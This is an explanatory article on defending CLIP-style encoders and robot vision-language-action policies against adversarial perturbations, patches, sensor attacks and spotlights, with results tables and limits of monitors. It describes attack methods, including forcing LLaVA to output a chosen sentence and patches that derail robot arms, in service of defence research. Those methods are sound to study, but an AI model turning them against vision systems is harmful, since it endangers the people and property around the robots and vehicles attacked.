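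These accounts discuss cameras, radar and warnings to drivers, but they don't describe the networks inside FSD or connect the crashes to a VLM. Nine crashes among millions of cars also don't give a crash rate, because the number of miles FSD drove in fog or glare is missing. The rate for human drivers in the same conditions is missing too. The crashes show that a driving system that relies on cameras can be in use in poor visibility and end up in a fatal collision, but not whether an encoder like CLIP's misread the road or whether a model with different training would have slowed down.

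## Training encoders and robot policies to withstand attack

Most defenses that researchers study against adversarial attacks change the model itself, unlike radar or a louder alert, which can help a car in fog without changing its vision model. The usual method, adversarial training, attacks a model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. This makes CLIP and robot policies much harder to attack, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and an attacker who adapts to it can undo much of the protection.

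### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training repeats the attacker's search for the worst small change throughout training. With weights $\theta$, images $x$, correct answers $y$ and a measure of error $\mathcal{L}$, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD to find a damaging $\delta$ for every image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed.

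The linear toy encoder used earlier to explain PGD shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. Its four weights were 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, so changing every pixel value by 8 levels could shift the similarity by up to 8 × 1.2 = 9.6. Adversarial training favours weights with a smaller total size. Dropping the two smallest, −0.2 and 0.1, would cut the largest possible shift to 7.2, but the model would lose any useful information those two pixels carried about ordinary images.

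### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied this to CLIP with a method called TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It changes only the image encoder $\phi$. Each ImageNet category $k$ has a caption with a fixed text embedding $t_k$, and the loss for a perturbed image $z$ of category $y$ is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)/\tau}}$$

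This is the image half of CLIP's original loss, with ImageNet's categories in place of the captions in a batch. Mao and colleagues reported that it improved robustness over CLIP by an average of more than 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. But they trained against a weak attack. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), it took two PGD steps and changed each pixel value by at most 1 level out of 255.

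*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identified two problems with TeCoA. It protects only the relationships between images and ImageNet's captions, so performance on other categories can suffer. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, while models such as LLaVA use its length too. If training turned an embedding of (3, 4) into (6, 8), its cosine similarity to a caption would not change, but LLaVA would receive numbers twice as large as those it had learned to use.

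Their method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It keeps the embedding of the perturbed image close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

For the doubled embedding above, this loss would be 25. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that keeping the new embedding close to the original limits how much its cosine similarity with any caption can change. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies within a distance $d$ of it, each similarity changes by at most $0.2d$. In the invented mug example, "a white mug" led "a white bowl" by 0.10. The first similarity could fall while the second rose, shrinking the lead by up to $0.4d$, so the label would be safe if $d$ stayed below 0.25.

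Both methods train on ImageNet with ten PGD steps and use only about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table shows results for a large CLIP encoder. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in training.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, no attack (%) | Other datasets, no attack (%) | Attack of 2 levels (%) | Attack of 4 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
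| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 levels | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2 levels | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4 levels | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4 levels | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On datasets other than ImageNet, FARE scores about 7 points higher than TeCoA on clean images, but its advantage under attack is small or absent. On ImageNet, TeCoA is much more robust, scoring 62.3% against FARE's 46.1% under an attack of 2 levels when both were trained at that strength. TeCoA may therefore suit a machine that sorts a fixed list of parts, but a household robot meets too many kinds of object for it.

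Schlarmann and colleagues then put the FARE encoders into LLaVA and left the rest of the model unchanged. Under an attack of 4 levels, accuracy on a general set of questions about pictures rose from zero to 30.5%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. Accuracy without an attack fell further on questions that required reading text in the picture, from 37.1% to 27.6%. They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks. The attack worked every time with the original encoder and never with the FARE encoder trained at 4 levels.

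### What later methods have added

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares several successors. One is QT-AFT, the method from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, which combines FARE's approach with detailed captions. Another is AGFT, an earlier method from Cui's group. The group's newest method, TRAG, penalises an embedding most for moving in directions that matter to the text encoder. It finds these directions by making small changes to the text encoder's input and measuring how its output shifts.

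The table gives average accuracy on 16 datasets, including ImageNet. Training and attacks both used a budget of 2 levels.

| Method | Small encoder, no attack (%) | Small encoder, attack (%) | Large encoder, no attack (%) | Large encoder, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (2022) | 49.2 | 26.3 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| FARE (2024) | 57.1 | 29.3 | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| QT-AFT (2025) | 56.1 | 29.9 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
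| AGFT (2026) | 56.4 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
| TRAG (2026) | 59.6 | 35.1 | 70.8 | 49.5 |

Switching to the large encoder raised TRAG's accuracy under attack by more than 14 points, while four years of new methods raised the small encoder's by about 9. TRAG's central idea accounts for little of its gain over FARE. When Cui and colleagues kept their training procedure but penalised movement equally in all directions, accuracy under attack was still 34.4%. Most of the improvement probably comes from combining a label-based loss, like TeCoA's, with a penalty like FARE's.

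These methods also work on SigLIP, the encoder family in many VLA models. Under attack, the original SigLIP ranked the right caption first for 0.5% of pictures in a standard retrieval test, and TRAG raised this to 37.9%. But inside LLaVA, TRAG was barely better than FARE, scoring 48.7% to FARE's 48.1% on general questions under one of the attacks. A better score for an encoder alone may therefore not make the model that uses it much better.

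All these tests used budgets of at most 4 levels, but the perturbations that misled commercial models usually needed 8 or 16. When the budget rose only from 2 to 4 levels, Schlarmann and colleagues' four hardened encoders lost about a quarter to a half of their accuracy under attack on the other datasets.

### Sketches and satellite pictures

Adversarial training mostly reduced CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, though it could plausibly have helped with natural distribution shift, since Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images improves robustness to both noise and attacks. With Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder, trained with a budget of 4 levels, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet-R and from 59.6% to 56.7% on sketches. With a budget of 2 levels, it fell by 2.4 points on ImageNet-R and did not fall on sketches. The drop was by far the largest on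 satellite pictures, from 62.6% to 25.4% even with the 2-level budget.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet is probably part of the cause. TRAG raised the small encoder's ImageNet accuracy by 9.3 points and lowered its ImageNet-R accuracy by 4.8. OpenAI found almost the same gain and loss in 2021 when it fitted a classifier to CLIP's embeddings without using attacks in training. None of these datasets isolates blur, fog or glare, so the results don't show whether a hardened encoder works better with a dirty lens.

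### Hardening the encoder inside OpenVLA

OpenVLA's builders changed its encoders during robot training, so nobody can simply swap in a hardened public encoder. Xu and colleagues instead hardened the encoder that OpenVLA already had. Let $E_0$ be that encoder, $E$ the new one, $v$ a camera image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch pasted on. They minimised

$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2$$

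with $\alpha$ at 0.5. The second term is FARE's loss with a patch instead of a faint perturbation, and the first preserves the encoder's output on clean images. The patch covered about 5% of the picture. It kept changing as the attack improved, and it restarted from random pixels every 1,000 steps so that the encoder would not learn to ignore just one pattern. The language model stayed as it was.

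The table shows average success over LIBERO's four suites. The second and third attacks are Taowen Wang and colleagues'.

| Patch in view | Success before training (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Random noise | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| Larger errors | 2.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong direction | 2.6 | 38.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' own attack | 0.0 | 34.2 |

The training almost completely removed the harm from a random patch, though it lowered success by about 1.5 points when no patch was present. This protection may be its most useful result for ordinary operation, since a robot is more likely to encounter a strange object than an attacker. But Xu and colleagues' attack still caused failure in 53% of the runs that would have succeeded with a random patch. Success under their attack ranged from 60.6% on the Spatial suite to 8.8% on the Long suite, where small errors have more time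 to accumulate.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can make an old patch fail without making the model hard to attack. Suppose that a patch $\delta_0$ causes the largest possible error in the original model. After training changes the weights to $\theta$, the damage from the old patch obeys

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\delta_0),y\big)\;\le\;\max_\delta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\delta),y\big)$$

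Testing with the old patch can therefore overstate how well the defence works, but not understate it. A fair test is adaptive, meaning that the attacker computes a new patch against the defended model.

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) ran both tests on OpenVLA-OFT, with a separate patch in each of its two camera images. They tested Xu and colleagues' training and their own alternative, which takes less compute because it copies protection already learned by policies trained on other tasks.

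| Suite and defence | No attack (%) | Old patches (%) | New patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, no defence | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal, trained on this suite | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Goal, copied from other suites | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Long, no defence | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long, trained on this suite | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| Long, copied from other suites | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |

With the old patches, the defence looks nearly complete on both suites. The new patches halved success on the Long suite, though success stayed far above the undefended 10%. A different kind of attack, which disrupts the model's attention, did even more damage. On the original OpenVLA and the Goal suite, the trained encoder gave 60.4% success against the attack it had trained on and 2.8% against the attention attack. A newer defence, SARF, reached 73.0% against the attention attack, but the same earlier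 paper introduced both SARF and that attack.

An adaptive attack that stops too early can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues needed 10,000 steps to show how vulnerable LLaVA was to attacks that make it output a chosen sentence, and the same attack did much worse with 500.

Copying the protection is useful to a robot owner who has fine-tuned a policy and can't repeat the adversarial training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtracted a policy's weights before adversarial training from its weights afterwards, then added the difference to another policy's encoder. They computed one difference from the Spatial suite and one from the Object suite. Because the two were nearly perpendicular (their cosine similarity was 0.09), averaging them reduced the typical length from 10.6 to 7.8. Scaling the average back up to 10.6 raised success on the Goal suite, with the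 old patches, from 76.6% to 95.4%.

On a real PiPER arm, the method raised the average success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, so the attacked arm still failed more than half the time.

### Lasers, ultrasound and electrical interference

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. Lu, Chen and colleagues studied six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones in *Phantom Menace*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. A laser can saturate a camera's sensor or add coloured stripes to the picture. A projector can add a false image. Electromagnetic interference can discolour parts of a picture or join pieces of different frames. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in a camera with image stabilisation, so the camera blurs the picture by correcting for movement that didn't happen.

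Lu, Chen and colleagues recorded some of these effects with real equipment, modelled others on published descriptions, and added them to simulated camera images. To defend the policies, they trained each one normally, then continued training on data in which 30% of the examples contained a random camera attack. The table averages their results for six camera attacks of medium strength over the four LIBERO suites.

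| Policy | No attack, before training (%) | After (%) | Attack, before training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 73.7 | 27.7 | 50.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 84.1 |

OpenVLA gained the most because it had the most room to improve. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 44.4% under ultrasound blur, but reached only 15.6% when interference joined pieces of different frames. The training probably also helps with ordinary motion blur, though this wasn't tested.

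The policies had trained on the same six kinds of attack, though the study calls the result robustness to out-of-distribution perturbations. The method is also closer to ordinary data augmentation than to the minimisation above, because the program drew attacks at random instead of searching for the worst one.

More seriously, the simulated attacks may be too weak. On a real Franka arm, a projected image cut π0's success from 10 out of 10 trials to 1, and π0-FAST's from 10 to none. In simulation, the two policies still averaged 91% and 84% success under the strong version of that attack. Lu, Chen and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned, but these figures do not support that. They report the defended policies' results only in simulation, so the table provides little evidence of how well the training would work against real equipment.

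### A policy that learned to ignore colour

Robustness training can also remove an ability that a robot needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked SmolVLA, a small open VLA model, with a spotlight. They searched for the most damaging colour, brightness, height and beam width, and the settings they found reduced simulated success to zero on all three suites they tried. Spotlights with random settings cut success on the Spatial suite from 81.2% to 15.4%.

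Training on images with randomly varied colours, brightness and sharpness gave the policy 78.8% success on the Spatial suite under the optimised spotlight. But the policy had learned to disregard colour, and it still succeeded up to 90.5% of the time on greyscale images.

Watanabe and colleagues then tested the policies on a real arm, which had to pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Without any attack, the undefended policy succeeded in 78.8% of trials, while policies with the new training succeeded in at most 48.8%. Picking a ball at random would be right half the time, so the policies with the new training may have been choosing at random.

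The solution was to vary saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness during training, but never hue. This raised success on the same task to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, which is good evidence that the choice of image changes in training had caused the problem. The simulated tasks did not reveal the problem because they could be solved without colour, a weakness shared by many robustness tests.

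### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since a better search may find a perturbation that the training missed. Randomised smoothing does offer one. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the winning label's share of all possible noisy copies is at least $p_A$ and no other label's share exceeds $p_B$, then no change to the image shorter than

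$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same bell-curve function as in Ford and colleagues' bound. With only two labels, the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and one of two labels wins 99% of the votes. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the radius is about 0.58. In the worst case, a change of length 0.25 would cut the winning label's share to 91%, a change of 0.5 would cut it to 63%, and at 0.58 the two labels would tie.

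A radius of 0.58 is small for a camera image. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 produces a total change of length 12.2, about 21 times the radius. A radius that large would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.2 with the same 99% vote, and noise five times as large as the brightness range would make the image unrecognisable. A patch covering 5% of the image can change about 7,500 values by up to the full range, producing a total change of length up to 87.

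The votes also take time. About 690 unanimous votes would show, with 99.9% confidence, that the share is at least 99%. OpenVLA processes about six pictures per second, so going through the copies one by one would take nearly two minutes for each movement.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the winning label is right, and it applies to only one picture at a time. In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues argue that certificates for robots need to cover whole trajectories, because small errors accumulate. Continuous outputs, such as joint angles, need a different version of the method because noisy copies of a picture rarely produce exactly the same number.

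### Extra cameras and joint sensors

Measures outside the model, such as adding a second camera, can help even if the model remains vulnerable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that on the Goal suite, the undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.8% of runs when only the outside camera's image contained a patch, in 61.4% when only the wrist camera's did, and in 22.2% when both did. If the two patches had acted independently, about 56% of runs with both would have succeeded. Each clean view evidently made up for much of the damage to the other. An extra camera is therefore much less useful against an attacker who can reach both views, or against steam that fogs every lens.

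A robot's arm can also be located without a camera, using sensors that measure the angles of its joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses this as a check, comparing the joint readings with the robot's apparent location in the camera image. Adversarial patches tend to shift the apparent location away from the real one, which fits the earlier observation that many patches look like pieces of robot arm.

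The researchers tested the check on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, which had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and completed the task in 16. Detecting all 20 attacks is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%. The check also continued to locate the robot correctly under natural visual changes, which matters because false alarms whenever the lighting changed would frustrate users.

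This check should miss attacks that don't change how the arm looks. Neither a false label on a jar nor a falsified video feed that replaces a doll with an apple would move the arm in the picture. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to design a patch that misplaces the duck but keeps the arm in the right place.

### Stopping, and limits on speed and force

A robot that detects an attack or an unreadable image could stop. This catches some problems whose cause the robot can't identify, but false alarms interrupt its work. If a monitor examined six images a second and wrongly rejected one in a thousand, it would halt a working robot about every three minutes. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false stops, delays and successful recoveries alongside detection rates. They also describe attacks that aim to freeze a robot or make it refuse repeatedly, and a strict rule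 about stopping would give such attackers another way to do this. Stopping can also be dangerous for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway.

A second model that reviews each plan can be misled along with the first, as happened in the web-agent tests. Liu and colleagues add that large models are often too slow to check every movement. They suggest running simple geometric checks all the time and having a larger model examine the situation less often or when something looks wrong.

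A controller can enforce limits on speed and force using joint and force sensors, regardless of the vision model's output. The kinetic energy of a moving part is $\tfrac12mv^2$, so a 4-kilogram arm segment carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. The case for these limits rests on mechanics, because none of the experiments above measured how much they reduce injuries or damage under attack.

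The real arm that Lu, Chen and colleagues tested collided with things, moved erratically, dropped objects and grasped the wrong ones. These failures suggest that the limits on speed and force would make collisions and erratic movements less harmful, but would do little about a dropped glass or a wrong grasp. The limits also wouldn't stop a robot from pouring bleach into ammonia, which is dangerous even when done slowly and gently.

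Limits on single movements can also miss gradual drift. If a controller allows 5 centimetres per action, an attacked arm can still travel a metre in 20 actions. A fixed boundary around the workspace would stop the arm at its edge if the controller calculates the arm's position from its joint angles. If the controller avoids people and objects using a map built from the attacked cameras, it may approve a movement straight into one.
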